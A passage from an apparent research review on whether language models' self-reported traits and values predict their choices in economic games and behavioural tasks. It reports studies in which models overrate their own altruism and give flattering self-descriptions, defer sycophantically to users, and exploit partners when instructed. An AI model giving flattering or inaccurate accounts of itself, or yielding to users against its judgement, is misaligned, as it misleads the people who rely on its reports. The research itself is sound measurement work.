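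This conclusion goes further than the evidence, which shows that cooperation is a poor guide to bargaining but not that the two are unrelated. The Anthropic models that cooperated about 70% of the time were not among the sixteen that played other models. Affonso also reports that Anthropic's models demanded 32% to 41%, while OpenAI's newest models demanded more and offered less in the ultimatum game, which suggests some link between cooperation and softer bargaining. Demanding half is also fair and fairly safe, so most players have reason to make similar demands, which would make a weak relation hard to see.

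Other games show a similar split. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared four models that answer directly with counterparts that reason at length first. Each model played one-shot games 100 times. The table lists each reasoning model after its counterpart.

| Model | Dictator game: share given | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperated | Public goods game: cooperated |
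|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 95% | 96% |
| o1 | 0.42 | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.47 | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.30 | 3% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.49 | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.41 | 100% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 0.32 | 96% | 93% |

Across these eight models, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and cooperation in the public goods game have a correlation of 0.99, so either game could be used to measure cooperation in both. Giving in the dictator game and cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma have a correlation of only 0.35, and with eight related models the true correlation could easily be zero. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 both gave away about half the money, but one almost always cooperated and the other almost never did.

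GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 give similarly but play the prisoner's dilemma in opposite ways, so a single "prosocial" score cannot predict both behaviors. A model's self-report of generosity may accurately describe its giving even if it defects in the prisoner's dilemma. Researchers should therefore score statements about giving, cooperating and making concessions separately, and say in advance which game each score should predict.

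### Choices with and without reasoning

In the same table, the reasoning model in all four families gave less and cooperated less than its non-reasoning counterpart. Cooperation fell by about 75 percentage points or more in both social dilemmas for OpenAI and Google, but by no more than six points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. DeepSeek-V3 already cooperated little in the prisoner's dilemma, so the drop there could only be small.

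Models can differ in training as well as reasoning, so Li and Shirado also tested GPT-4o alone under different instructions. In a one-shot public goods game, it cooperated in 96% of trials when it answered directly and in 33% when it first reasoned through 15 steps. Asking it to reconsider its first decision also cut cooperation by more than half. But GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one example the last was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest", so the steps may have reduced cooperation partly by giving the model a selfish goal.

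Reasoning had less consistent effects on punishment. In one game, players could pay to punish someone who had mistreated a third person. GPT-4o did so 98% of the time and the reasoning model o1 only 59%, but in the DeepSeek and Claude families the reasoning version punished more than the non-reasoning one.

Results from newer models don't support a general rule that reasoning makes models selfish. In Affonso's repeated games, extended thinking changed the cooperation rate of Claude Haiku 4.5 by half a percentage point and that of Gemini 2.5 Flash by two. The standard versions also wrote out reasons before choosing, so this compares more reasoning with less. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested reasoning models from the Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 generations. These models cooperated 91.2% of the time with a generous partner and 17.7%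 with an extortionate one. They always cooperated in a harmony game, where cooperating pays best whatever the partner does, while models without reasoning made mistakes in it. Reasoning may therefore make choices depend more on payoffs and partners, which would lower cooperation in one-shot dilemmas but not in every game.

If a model answers the questionnaire with reasoning switched off and plays the game with it switched on, that difference alone could produce a gap between its self-reported traits and its choices, so both tasks should use the same mode.

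### Stakes and language

Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same positive number doesn't change which move is best, so it shouldn't change the choices of a player who cares only about payoffs. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested this by having five models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves. They multiplied the payoffs by ten numbers, from 0.01 to 1,000, and wrote the prompt in five languages, collecting 200,000 decisions.

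| Model | Lowest cooperation rate at any scale | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 40% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

Chance alone can produce a range between a model's highest and lowest rates, so the researchers shuffled the scale labels to see how large that range would be. All five models' ranges were larger than chance could plausibly explain. Grok had both the lowest and the highest rate of any model, so it was the least cooperative of the five at one scale and the most cooperative at another. A questionnaire that ranked the models correctly at one of these scales would therefore rank them wrongly at the other, even though the game was the same.

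Most of the change occurred at small payoffs, and rates moved in different directions in different models. The researchers suggest several possible causes, including that numbers below 1 are rare in such games and that the story in the prompt stays the same while the numbers change. Their design can't separate these explanations. Human players also respond to the size of the stakes, but usually modestly.

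The language of the prompt changed how much the models cooperated and how sensitive their cooperation was to scale, and the most cooperative language differed from model to model. The wording may explain some of this, because the Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties but told the model to maximise its reward. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), which used the same testing framework, found that changing the language sometimes affected choices as much as changing the model. A model's answers to an English questionnaire may therefore be poor predictors of its choices in a game played in Vietnamese.

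Even telling a model what its character was did not have a consistent effect. Han and colleagues began each prompt with "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when told that they were selfish. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more when told that they were cooperative, while Qwen and Grok still did the opposite. The prompt presented the game as a criminal interrogation, so some models may have taken a "cooperative" suspect to be one who helps the police. If so, researchers could also misread a self-report in which a model calls itself cooperative.

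The study also found that in all five models, a player's own previous move predicted its next move better than its partner's previous move did. This is a reason not to count every round as a separate observation, since ten rounds in which a model repeats its opening move provide much less information than ten separate games.

### How long the game lasts and what the prompt asks for

Some changes to a game should affect choices. If an interaction is likely to end soon, players have less to gain from a good relationship. In the usual prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, a selfish player whose partner never forgives can earn 3 per round by cooperating, or 5 once and 1 from then on by defecting. If the game continues with probability δ after each round, cooperating is at least as good when

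3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

which holds when δ is at least 0.5.

*Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models adapt to this. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama-3.3-70B what they would do in the first round and after each possible outcome of the previous round, 50 times each. When the probability of stopping after each round was raised from 1% to 50%, Gemini and GPT-5 cooperated less in some situations, as theory predicts. Claude and Llama didn't change. Claude always went back to cooperating after both players had defected, which a partner can exploit. With a 50% chance of stopping, a partner who always defects earns 7.3 points on average against Claude's strategy, compared with 6 for one who always cooperates.

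Mentioning a stopping probability also changed some strategies. When the prompt gave the game's length only as "several rounds", Llama often cooperated after a defection. When the prompt gave a stopping probability, whether 1% or 50%, Llama cooperated only if both players had just cooperated.

All five models were told that a game would last exactly ten rounds, but only GPT-5 defected in the last round. The other four cooperated throughout, although defecting in the last round always pays more. In a working draft, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) found a similar pattern in a public goods game with Qwen 2.5 models. These models contributed more when the game had no fixed end, but did not stop contributing in a round they were told was the last.

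The number of past rounds in the prompt can also affect how often a model cooperates. *The Memory Curse* (2026) tested models without reasoning in a prisoner's dilemma. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 87% of the time with no history, 59% with ten rounds and 25% with 80. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B cooperated almost every time at every length.

Instructions about the goal had the clearest effects. Pal and colleagues added single sentences to their prompt. When told to "exploit the other agent as much as possible", all five models almost always defected. "Maximize your own number of points" had nearly the same effect on Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o, and "Be a saint" made four of the five cooperate unconditionally. Models can also respond to the same instruction in opposite ways. Za, Panos and Čuhel found this when they told models to be "rational" in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour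 in Large Language Model Agents*, a study of seven models presented at the ICML conference in 2026.

A model that follows an instruction to exploit a partner may still have stable preferences, just as an employee who did the same might. But a self-report collected without an instruction is not a sound basis for predicting choices made under one. Grok's play also changed when only the units differed, which is harder to reconcile with any stable preference over payoffs.

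Small differences in design may also explain why studies disagree about the same model. In Affonso's cooperation games, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated only 14% of the time after its partner had cooperated, and slightly more often (22%) after its partner had defected. In the experiment by Pal and colleagues, which used the same payoffs as Affonso's standard prisoner's dilemma, Llama always cooperated after mutual cooperation. A self-report from Llama could match one of these results but not both. Affonso pooled ten games, let models explain their choices and used a temperature of 1, whereas Pal and colleagues required a single-letter answer and used settings that made answers nearly deterministic.

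Models can behave more consistently across versions of one game than across different games. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) used a game in which two players take turns either taking money, which ends the game, or passing. The choice of model affected play more than changing the final payoffs or the type of prompt did.

### Forecasting choices from other choices

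Za and colleagues tested how consistent a model's choices are across strategic scenarios. They collected over 200,000 decisions and used a model's behaviour in 5 to 10 scenarios to forecast choices they had held out. The average R² was 0.51, and the highest was 0.70.

R² compares a forecaster's errors with those of someone who always guesses the average:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared forecast errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

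Suppose a model cooperates in 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of runs in four new scenarios, and the forecasts were 40%, 30%, 50% and 60%. The squared errors add up to 1,000. Guessing the average of 50% for each scenario would give 2,000, so R² is 1 − 1,000/2,000, or 0.5. Perfect forecasts have an R² of 1, and forecasts worse than guessing the average have a negative R².

An R² of 0.51 requires a correlation of at least 0.71 between forecasts and behaviour. In people, the best trait questionnaires correlate with play at about 0.20, which gives an R² of at most 0.04. The typical error of a forecast with an R² of 0.51 is about 30% smaller than that of guessing the average, compared with only 2% smaller for an R² of 0.04.

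These figures aren't fully comparable. Almost all models tend to defect in some scenarios, and a forecaster who recognises those scenarios will predict well without knowing much about the particular model. Trait questionnaires, by contrast, are usually judged on how well they rank respondents in the same game. A fair test would use both methods to predict the same choices by the same models.

A few observed choices are still the right benchmark for the questionnaire, because asking a model to make ten choices is about as easy as asking it ten questions about itself. The questionnaire is worth adding only if it improves the forecast. Suppose earlier choices correlate at 0.71 with new ones, and the questionnaire correlates at 0.20 with those new choices. If the questionnaire is unrelated to the earlier choices, adding it raises R² from 0.50 to 0.54. If it correlates at 0.28 with them, it adds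 nothing, because the earlier choices already contain the same information. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) applies a similar standard to twelve models on nine public benchmarks, comparing their self-reports with forecasts based on observed behaviour rather than with chance. It concludes that what models say about themselves is generic.

A questionnaire could still be useful when researchers can't observe similar choices in advance, especially since preferences fitted to one dilemma may not carry over to another. But they would then be using it to predict behaviour in an unfamiliar situation, where a general self-report least resembles the choice.

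## Personality questionnaires and specific intention questions as predictors

Most researchers who have compared models' questionnaire answers with their behaviour had the models gamble on cards, answer factual questions or advise strangers, rather than play economic games. These studies can show whether self-reports predict behaviour in these tasks, but any conclusion about sharing money or defecting is an inference.

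### Broad traits

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests. Six were small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and six were large, including Llama-3.1-405B, Qwen3-235B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Each model answered a Big Five questionnaire and a scale of self-regulation, the ability to control one's behaviour and pursue goals.

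The models then did four tasks:

- **Risk:** The model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, gaining points for good cards and losing them for bad ones.
- **Bias:** It matched words linked to two social groups, such as typically White and typically Black names, with good or bad attributes.
- **Honesty:** It answered factual questions and rated its confidence, then rated it again on review. The researchers compared the first rating with the model's accuracy and the two ratings with each other, which gave two measures.
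- **Sycophancy:** It gave its view on a moral dilemma, then saw the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion. The researchers recorded whether it changed its answer to agree.

Each model completed the questionnaires and tasks 27 times, with three runs for each combination of three system prompts and three temperatures. The expected direction of each link between a trait and a task came from research on people. For example, people with more self-regulation tend to take fewer risks, and agreeable people tend to conform more. About 24% of these links were statistically significant in the models, and 52% of those had the same direction as in people, compared with 50% expected by chance.

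Larger models did somewhat better. When the researchers counted every link, significant or not, the smaller Llama and Qwen models matched the human direction 43% to 50% of the time, compared with 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3-235B. Only Qwen3-235B's result was clearly above chance, which is limited evidence. If all 12 models were guessing and their results were independent, there would still be a 46% chance that at least one model's 95% confidence interval excluded 50%.

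Han and colleagues found few links between traits and behavior that held across models, so a model's self-reported traits did little to predict what it would do. A consistent link would have been useful even if it ran opposite to the expected direction. For example, if models that reported being agreeable were always less sycophantic, an observer could use their agreeableness scores to predict sycophancy.

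The six small models described themselves as more open and agreeable and less neurotic than versions without the extra training did, and their Big Five answers varied about 40% less. The models' self-descriptions were therefore not simply random, but they still predicted little.

### Questions about the specific act

Broad traits predict single acts poorly in people too, which could explain part of the result. If a trait's true correlation with a behaviour is 0.20 and a researcher has 27 observations of each, the correlation will be significant only about one time in six, but when it is significant it will almost always have the right sign. Weak correlations can therefore explain why so few links were significant, but not why only about half of those went in the same direction as in people.

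In 2026, Kocielnik and colleagues, the same team with one new member, tested this objection by giving 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, versions of the same four tasks. They compared the Big Five questionnaire with questions based on the Theory of Planned Behavior, which predicts an act from the intention to do it. A trait item might ask whether the model sees itself as cautious, while a specific item asked whether it intended to flip cards carefully when making risky decisions in the card game.

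For each task, the researchers wrote questions about two contrasting policies and scored the model's behaviour by how closely it followed the policy in the questions. They didn't tell the model to act on its answers. The table gives the average correlation within models between answers and behaviour when the questions and the task were in the same conversation and when they were in separate ones. The last column shows how similar the behaviour was in the two arrangements.

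| Task | The two policies | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Consistency of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Avoid losses, or seek gains | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Sycophancy | Judge independently, or defer when uncertain | 0.47 | -0.07 | -0.02 |
| Honesty | Match confidence to accuracy, or keep it stable | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Implicit bias | Sort without bias, or sort fast and intuitively | -0.59 | -0.66 | 0.98 |

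When the questions and tasks were in the same conversation, the specific questions had a pooled correlation of 0.40 with behaviour on the first three tasks, close to the 0.47 found for intentions in people. The honesty figures in the table come from questions about attitudes rather than intentions. On the same three tasks, the better of two Big Five traits had a correlation of only 0.06 or 0.07. Across all four tasks, three of the 88 correlations between traits and behaviour were significant, where about four would be expected by chance, and only one of the three had the expected sign.

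This comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of specific questions. A model can give very different answers about avoiding losses and seeking gains, and those differences may correlate with its behaviour. The Big Five items mention neither policy, so a model's trait scores could vary only with the temperature, system prompt and random seed. A questionnaire can fail to predict behaviour under those conditions and still rank different models correctly, as in the invented example of three models and their gifts.

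Unreliable trait scores are a less likely explanation for the weak correlation. The four traits used in the comparison had internal consistencies between 0.61 and 0.72, averaged over models. At those levels, a true correlation of 0.20 would appear as about 0.16, more than twice the correlation the study found.

The correlation between how strongly a model endorsed a policy and how closely it followed it also differed greatly between models. Pooled over the tasks, it was 0.75 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.72 for Qwen3-235B, but -0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which tended to follow a policy less the more strongly it endorsed it.

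### A stable disposition or text the model can see

When a model answers questions about itself and plays a game in the same conversation, its answers may match its behaviour because a stable disposition affects both, or because the model is staying consistent with the earlier questions and its own answers. If they still match when the questions and the game are in separate conversations, something more lasting than the earlier text must be producing the match.

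For sycophancy, self-reports no longer matched behaviour when the two were measured in separate conversations. The models' self-reports stayed fairly similar between the two arrangements (a correlation of 0.59), but their behaviour changed sharply. Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never gave in to the user after answering questions about independent judgement in the same conversation, but gave in most of the time in a separate one. The questions had changed the behaviour they were meant to predict, so an evaluator who kept both parts in one conversation would have greatly overestimated how independent these models usually are.

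For honesty, most of the match between self-reports and behavior remained, which is the study's best evidence for a stable disposition that self-reports can detect. Kocielnik and colleagues treat this result as provisional because their two honesty policies aren't true opposites and they couldn't run one of their checks. For risk, the correlation was weak in both arrangements, and the difference between them could be due to chance.

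The implicit bias result is stable but negative, as the researchers expected from studies of people who try to suppress a bias. A simpler explanation is that many models endorse sorting without bias but make stereotyped associations whatever the questions were about. Their behaviour then fits the policy they endorse less well than the other one, which produces a negative correlation even if the models aren't trying to suppress a bias.

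Across the pooled tasks, only two of the 11 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama-3.3-70B, still had a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations. Qwen3-235B's correlation fell from 0.72 to -0.14. Even the positive results rest on less evidence than they seem to, because the task prompt in a separate conversation is the same whichever policy the questions were about. Much of the correlation may therefore come from one comparison, namely whether the model prefers the policy that its usual behaviour resembles. The confidence intervals are also probably too narrow, because they treat each model's 54 observations as independent.

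The same problem could arise in an economic game. A model that says it will return half the money in the trust game might do so in the same conversation but return nothing in a new one. The results above don't show whether this would happen, because returning money might be as stable as the models' honesty scores or as changeable as their sycophancy.

### Questions written for language models

Kocielnik and colleagues still think self-reports can help people choose between models, because they found that differences between models' self-reports correlated with differences in their behaviour. Contreras tested this use with more models and with the 300 items described above, which are about things that models visibly do. If questionnaires written for humans fail only because their questions are wrong for models, these items should predict behaviour better.

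The questions worked well by the usual standards for questionnaires. The answers from 25 models formed five clear dimensions, each with an internal consistency of at least 0.93, and the same dimensions appeared when Contreras analysed each half of the data separately. None of the dimensions was reliably related to the Big Five.

To measure behaviour, he wrote 20 ordinary user requests that gave models room to show these tendencies without requiring them. Each of the 25 models answered every request five times, giving 2,500 responses. People rated 300 of these. Three of the models also rated all the responses except those from their own developer's models. The table shows how well each self-report score predicted the human ratings, and how well the human and model ratings agreed.

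| Dimension | A high score means that the model | Self-report and human ratings | Human and judge ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user and engages with the request | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | Stays within the request and withholds its own judgement | -0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | Is cautious and refuses ambiguous requests | -0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | Is original, confident and opinionated | 0.10 | 0.55 |
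| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help | 0.40 | 0.53 |

The average correlation between self-reports and human ratings was 0.09, with a 95% interval from -0.07 to 0.18. Guardedness is the most informative case because people and judge models agreed fairly well about which models were cautious, so there were real differences to predict, yet self-reports didn't predict them. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as a little less guarded than average, but people rated it well above average.

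Verbosity is a possible exception. Its correlation of 0.40 is about 70% of the maximum possible given the noise in the ratings, but with 25 models the interval runs from -0.18 to 0.70. Models' verbosity scores also barely predicted how many words they wrote (a correlation of 0.12). The scores may predict how padded a response feels to a reader better than how long it is.

These results make human vocabulary an unlikely explanation for the gap, but the format of the questions may still contribute. Contreras also wrote multiple-choice items about what the model would do in a given situation. The models' rankings on these items were unrelated to their rankings on the agreement items about the same tendencies (an average correlation of -0.07). An agreement scale may prompt a model to answer as people answer surveys, which may differ from how it answers a user. The 20 requests may also have given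 the models too few chances to show some of the tendencies.

### Questions that reveal what they measure

Models may also give consistent answers because they can tell what a questionnaire is about. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compares questionnaire scores with how likely a model is to write particular replies. The study tested eight open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS families on two Big Five questionnaires and two questionnaires covering the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, such as benevolence, security and power.

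The replies came from an existing set of 104 real requests for advice or conversation, each with five possible responses. In earlier work, 681 people had rated how closely the responses matched their own thinking and filled in questionnaires about themselves. A response received a benevolence label if people who valued benevolence tended to identify with it.

A model produces a response piece by piece, so the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its pieces. For example, three pieces with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 give a response with a probability of 0.01. Because these products become extremely small, the researchers used their logarithms. For each value, they averaged the log-probabilities of the responses with that label:

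score for a value = average of log P(response | request)

They first averaged within each request, so that a request with several benevolence responses counted no more than a request with one. They then ranked the ten values by score and compared this ranking with the questionnaire ranking. They did the same for the five traits.

| Comparison | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Long and short value questionnaires | 0.74 |
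| Long value questionnaire and response probabilities | 0.31 |
| Long and short Big Five questionnaires | 0.77 |
| Long Big Five questionnaire and response probabilities | 0.26 |

Two questionnaires on the same subject agreed much better with each other than either did with the probabilities. Results varied widely between models, partly because one change can easily upset a ranking of five traits. Summing log-probabilities penalises long responses, since every extra token lowers the total, but the gap in agreement remained when the researchers averaged over tokens instead.

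The two measures also differed in how consistent they were across items for the same trait. On the long Big Five questionnaire, the trait that an item was meant to measure explained 49% of the variation in a model's answers, compared with about 9% when the researchers shuffled the trait labels. For the response probabilities, the real labels explained no more variation than shuffled ones did. A model that agreed with one item about benevolence usually agreed with the next, but a high probability of writing one benevolent response did not predict a high probability of writing another.

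Song and colleagues suggest that models recognise what the questionnaire items measure. When asked whether an item measured a given trait or value, the models scored between 0.69 and 0.83 out of 1 on average for the questionnaires, but only 0.09 for the everyday responses. The researchers then made the items less obvious, for instance by changing "is talkative" to a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. On the rewritten Big Five items, the intended trait explained only 24% of the variation. The drop for the value questionnaire was smaller (from 53% to 43%) and could be due to chance.

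This is good evidence that obvious wording makes models look more consistent than they are. A social connection scale would have the same weakness, because a statement about feeling close to people is obviously about social connection.

The evidence that questionnaires mispredict what models write is less conclusive. If the probabilities of benevolent responses don't vary together, the benevolence score is mostly noise, and no questionnaire could predict it well. Song and colleagues respond that the responses carry information about values, because people's questionnaire answers predicted which responses they identified with, even among people whose data hadn't been used to choose the labels. That shows the responses can measure values in people, but leaves open whether models lack stable values or whether the probability of someone else's exact wording is a poor way to detect them, since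 it also depends on style.

### Stated values and advice in models and people

People also show weak agreement between their stated values and their choices. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave the longer of the two value questionnaires to ten models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3, and to 55 people in the United States, 47 of whom passed enough attention checks to be kept in the data. Both groups then chose between courses of action in situations taken from Reddit posts.

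In one situation, a separated parent learns that her former partner plans to take their three-year-old son to his new girlfriend's house, although the parents had agreed to discuss such introductions first. GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 wrote four options, each representing a different value. They include insisting on being consulted in future, proposing a meeting to clarify the agreement, and focusing on how much the boy will enjoy a bouncy castle. Experts who checked a sample matched the actions to the intended values about 91% of the time.

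The correlation between stated values and the values behind chosen actions was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for people. Each correlation is based on scores for only ten values. If those values are treated as a sample, the 95% interval runs from about -0.39 to 0.79 for the models and from about -0.30 to 0.83 for people. The study therefore can't show that people's choices fit their stated values better than models' do, or that either correlation differs from zero.

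The options may account for part of the mismatch. On average across the situations, the models and the people favoured almost exactly the same values (a correlation of 0.99). Proposing a meeting may be better advice than appealing to family traditions, so even a person who values tradition most could choose the meeting without contradicting herself.

The ten models also made almost the same choices as one another, with correlations of at least 0.99 for every pair. This left little variation for a questionnaire to predict, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, where models differ widely. The human participants varied much more, with some pairs having nearly identical priorities and others nearly opposite ones.

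### Scenarios checked on people first

A mismatch is easier to interpret if the task is known to reflect the trait in people. *ActTraitBench* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses scenarios written for narrow parts of the Big Five, such as sociability, anxiety and trust. In each, the respondent gives a number from 0 to 99, such as points to allocate or a price premium, and then explains it. GPT-5.4 converts the number and explanation into a trait score from 1 to 5. The format is closer to an economic game than the other tasks are, but the result is a trait rating rather than an amount given or returned.

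The researchers tested the scenarios on Chinese-speaking participants over three rounds and replaced those that didn't correlate with their self-reports. Eleven scenarios remained, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.54. These are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the scenarios for their correlations and didn't test the final set on new people. Compassion and trust, the traits most closely related to behaviour in economic games, had the two weakest correlations (0.28 and 0.21).

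Yang and colleagues then tested 14 models and measured the gap as the squared difference between the self-reported score and the score from the scenarios, averaged over the Big Five. The gap was 0.45 for people and larger for 11 of the 14 models, reaching 2.17 for MiniMax-M2.5. Qwen3-1.7B had the smallest gap, 0.19, but it is a very small model that gave answers near the middle of the scale on both measures, so its small gap is little evidence that it acts on what it says.

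Thirteen of the 14 models scored lower on neuroticism in their self-reports than in their decisions. GLM-5, for example, scored 1.08 out of 5 in its self-report and 3.39 in its decisions. This pattern fits the general tendency of models to give flattering answers.

The average scores that Yang and colleagues publish show that the models' self-reports also mostly did not rank them in the right order, which does not follow from the large gap alone. Across the 14 models, self-reports and decisions correlate at 0.45 for conscientiousness, -0.42 for neuroticism and between -0.17 and 0.07 for the other three traits. With so few models, none of these correlations differs clearly from zero, but the pattern resembles what Contreras found with other questions and other behaviour.

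### Giving the model a persona

Persona prompts offer a stronger test than changes of temperature or random seed, because they should make a model differ in ways that matter. Han and colleagues told models to be agreeable, then tried to detect this instruction from the models' questionnaire answers or their behaviour. An increase of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that a model had the persona by about 50. The same increase in sycophantic behaviour multiplied them by only 1.03, so sycophancy predicted the persona no better than chance. A persona with high self-regulation likewise changed self-reports but not risk-taking. The results were similar for three ways of wording the personas, although one produced a small but significant change in sycophancy.

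In the later study by Kocielnik and colleagues, 30 character descriptions made self-reports more stable between conversations in three-quarters of the combinations of model and task, but didn't make them better predictors. When the task was in a separate conversation, the correlation between self-reports and behavior rose only from -0.07 to 0.09 for sycophancy and fell from 0.53 to 0.38 for honesty. Models whose self-reports hadn't matched their behavior across conversations still showed no match.

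Demographic personas produced a similar split between the long questionnaire and the response probabilities. Song and colleagues told seven of their models to answer as, for example, a man, a woman, someone over 80 or someone on the political left. They compared the resulting changes in values with real differences between groups in the European Social Survey. On a scale from -1 (opposite directions) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same direction), the similarity averaged 0.60 for the questionnaire and -0.03 for the response probabilities. The questionnaire also exaggerated the differences between groups. Relative to the spread of values, its changes were more than three times as large as those in the survey.

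Personas can affect choices, however. *ActTraitBench* assigned models characters with a trait score of 4 or 2 on the five-point scale. On average, the models' self-reports missed the target by 0.44 points and their decisions by 0.59. A model whose decisions stayed at the midpoint of 3 would have missed by a full point, so most models' decisions moved towards the assigned character. Self-reports were closer to the target than decisions in 12 of the 14 models, but the difference was tiny in several of these. GPT-4o missed by 0.48 in its self-reports and 0.49 in its decisions, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Pro missed by 0.12 and 0.55.

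This may be because each scenario was written for one narrow part of personality. A character described as highly sociable has a reason to choose company when a scenario offers it, whereas an agreeable character has no obvious reason to change its mind about a moral dilemma. The principle of matching the question to the act would predict this difference. Huang and colleagues also found that models could follow such instructions. When told to select the action that fitted a given value, four models were right 88.7% of the time on average. They did slightly worse when told to answer as someone who holds that value, but the largest average drop was only 3.9 percentage points, for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

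Yang and colleagues narrowed the gap further by having models write down their traits, say which ones the situation involved, and plan a consistent action before deciding. This reduced the average gap from 1.13 to 0.89 and helped 12 of the 13 models with complete results. In a test on seven models, simply reminding the model of its persona achieved about four-fifths of the reduction. Mahajan and colleagues, by contrast, found that adding a model's own ranking of 16 values to the prompt often made its choices match that ranking less closely. In both cases the model could read the description it was supposed to follow. Such prompts may help a developer keep an assistant in character, but they change how the model behaves, so they can't show whether its self-report would have predicted its choices without them.

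## Self-reported altruism, trust and social connection compared with game choices

Altruism and trust are much closer than the Big Five traits to what economic games measure, so a model's answers about them should be more likely to predict how it plays. One of the most direct comparisons so far is *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025), which tested 24 models from nine developers in late 2025, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4 and Llama 4 Maverick.

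### An altruism scale and forced choices

Each model rated 15 statements from 1 to 7, and Andric converted the average to a percentage. Most of the statements concern the advice a model gives, for example whether it usually encourages a user to do a small favour that would help someone else a lot.

The models also took a word association test. They sorted 32 words, such as "generous" and "greedy", into "self-interest" or "other-interest". The score is

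P(positive word → other-interest) + P(negative word → self-interest) − 1

and runs from −1 to 1. Andric adapted the task from the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair words with categories. Models have no comparable reaction times, so the score mostly shows whether a model knows which words describe selfishness, as Andric acknowledges.

To measure behaviour, Andric had the models choose between a selfish and an altruistic option in 17 scenarios, three times each. For example, they chose whether to keep $10 or split it evenly with an anonymous person, whether to keep $100 or donate it all, and whether to spend a free Saturday relaxing or helping a neighbour move. In a pilot, Andric had also offered a balanced third option, but every model chose it every time.

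| Comparison across 24 models | Correlation | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rating and choices | 0.36 | −0.04 to 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Word association and choices | 0.22 | −0.19 to 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Word association and self-rating | 0.34 | −0.06 to 0.65 | 0.09 |

If the true correlation between self-ratings and choices is 0.36, about 62% of the models with above-average self-ratings would also make above-average numbers of altruistic choices. A correlation of that size would be respectable for a questionnaire. Chapman and colleagues found a correlation of 0.32 between Americans' self-rated altruism and their giving in a dictator game, and altruism scales had an average correlation of 0.14 in the studies that Thielmann and colleagues pooled.

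But the interval includes zero, and Andric concludes that what models say about their values "does not predict what they will do". This conclusion is too strong, because with 24 models a true correlation of 0.36 would reach significance only about 40% of the time. Andric says elsewhere that the study is too small to show that the two are unrelated. The result also depends on individual models. In the published scores, leaving out GPT-OSS-120B, which is low on both measures, reduces the correlation to 0.24, while leaving out Grok 4 Fast raises it to 0.44.

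The word association test was less likely to predict choices because nearly all the models did well on it. The average score was 0.87, and 42% of the models scored above 0.9. In Andric's pilot with eight models, those with stronger altruistic associations tended to behave more selfishly (a correlation of −0.63). With 24 models, the correlation was slightly positive.

### Rating too high and ranking wrongly

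On average, the models rated themselves as 77.5% altruistic but chose the altruistic option 65.6% of the time, a gap of 11.9 percentage points (95% interval 7.1 to 16.7). Eighteen of the 24 models rated themselves more than five points above their rate of altruistic choices. The effect size (Cohen's d) was 1.08, so the average gap was slightly larger than the standard deviation of the gaps.

The table shows that the models don't all overrate themselves equally, so subtracting 11.9 points from each self-rating wouldn't predict exactly how each model would choose.

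| Model | Self-rating | Rank out of 24 | Altruistic choices | Rank out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 92% | 1 | 73% | Joint 4 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 89% | 2 | 56% | 21 |
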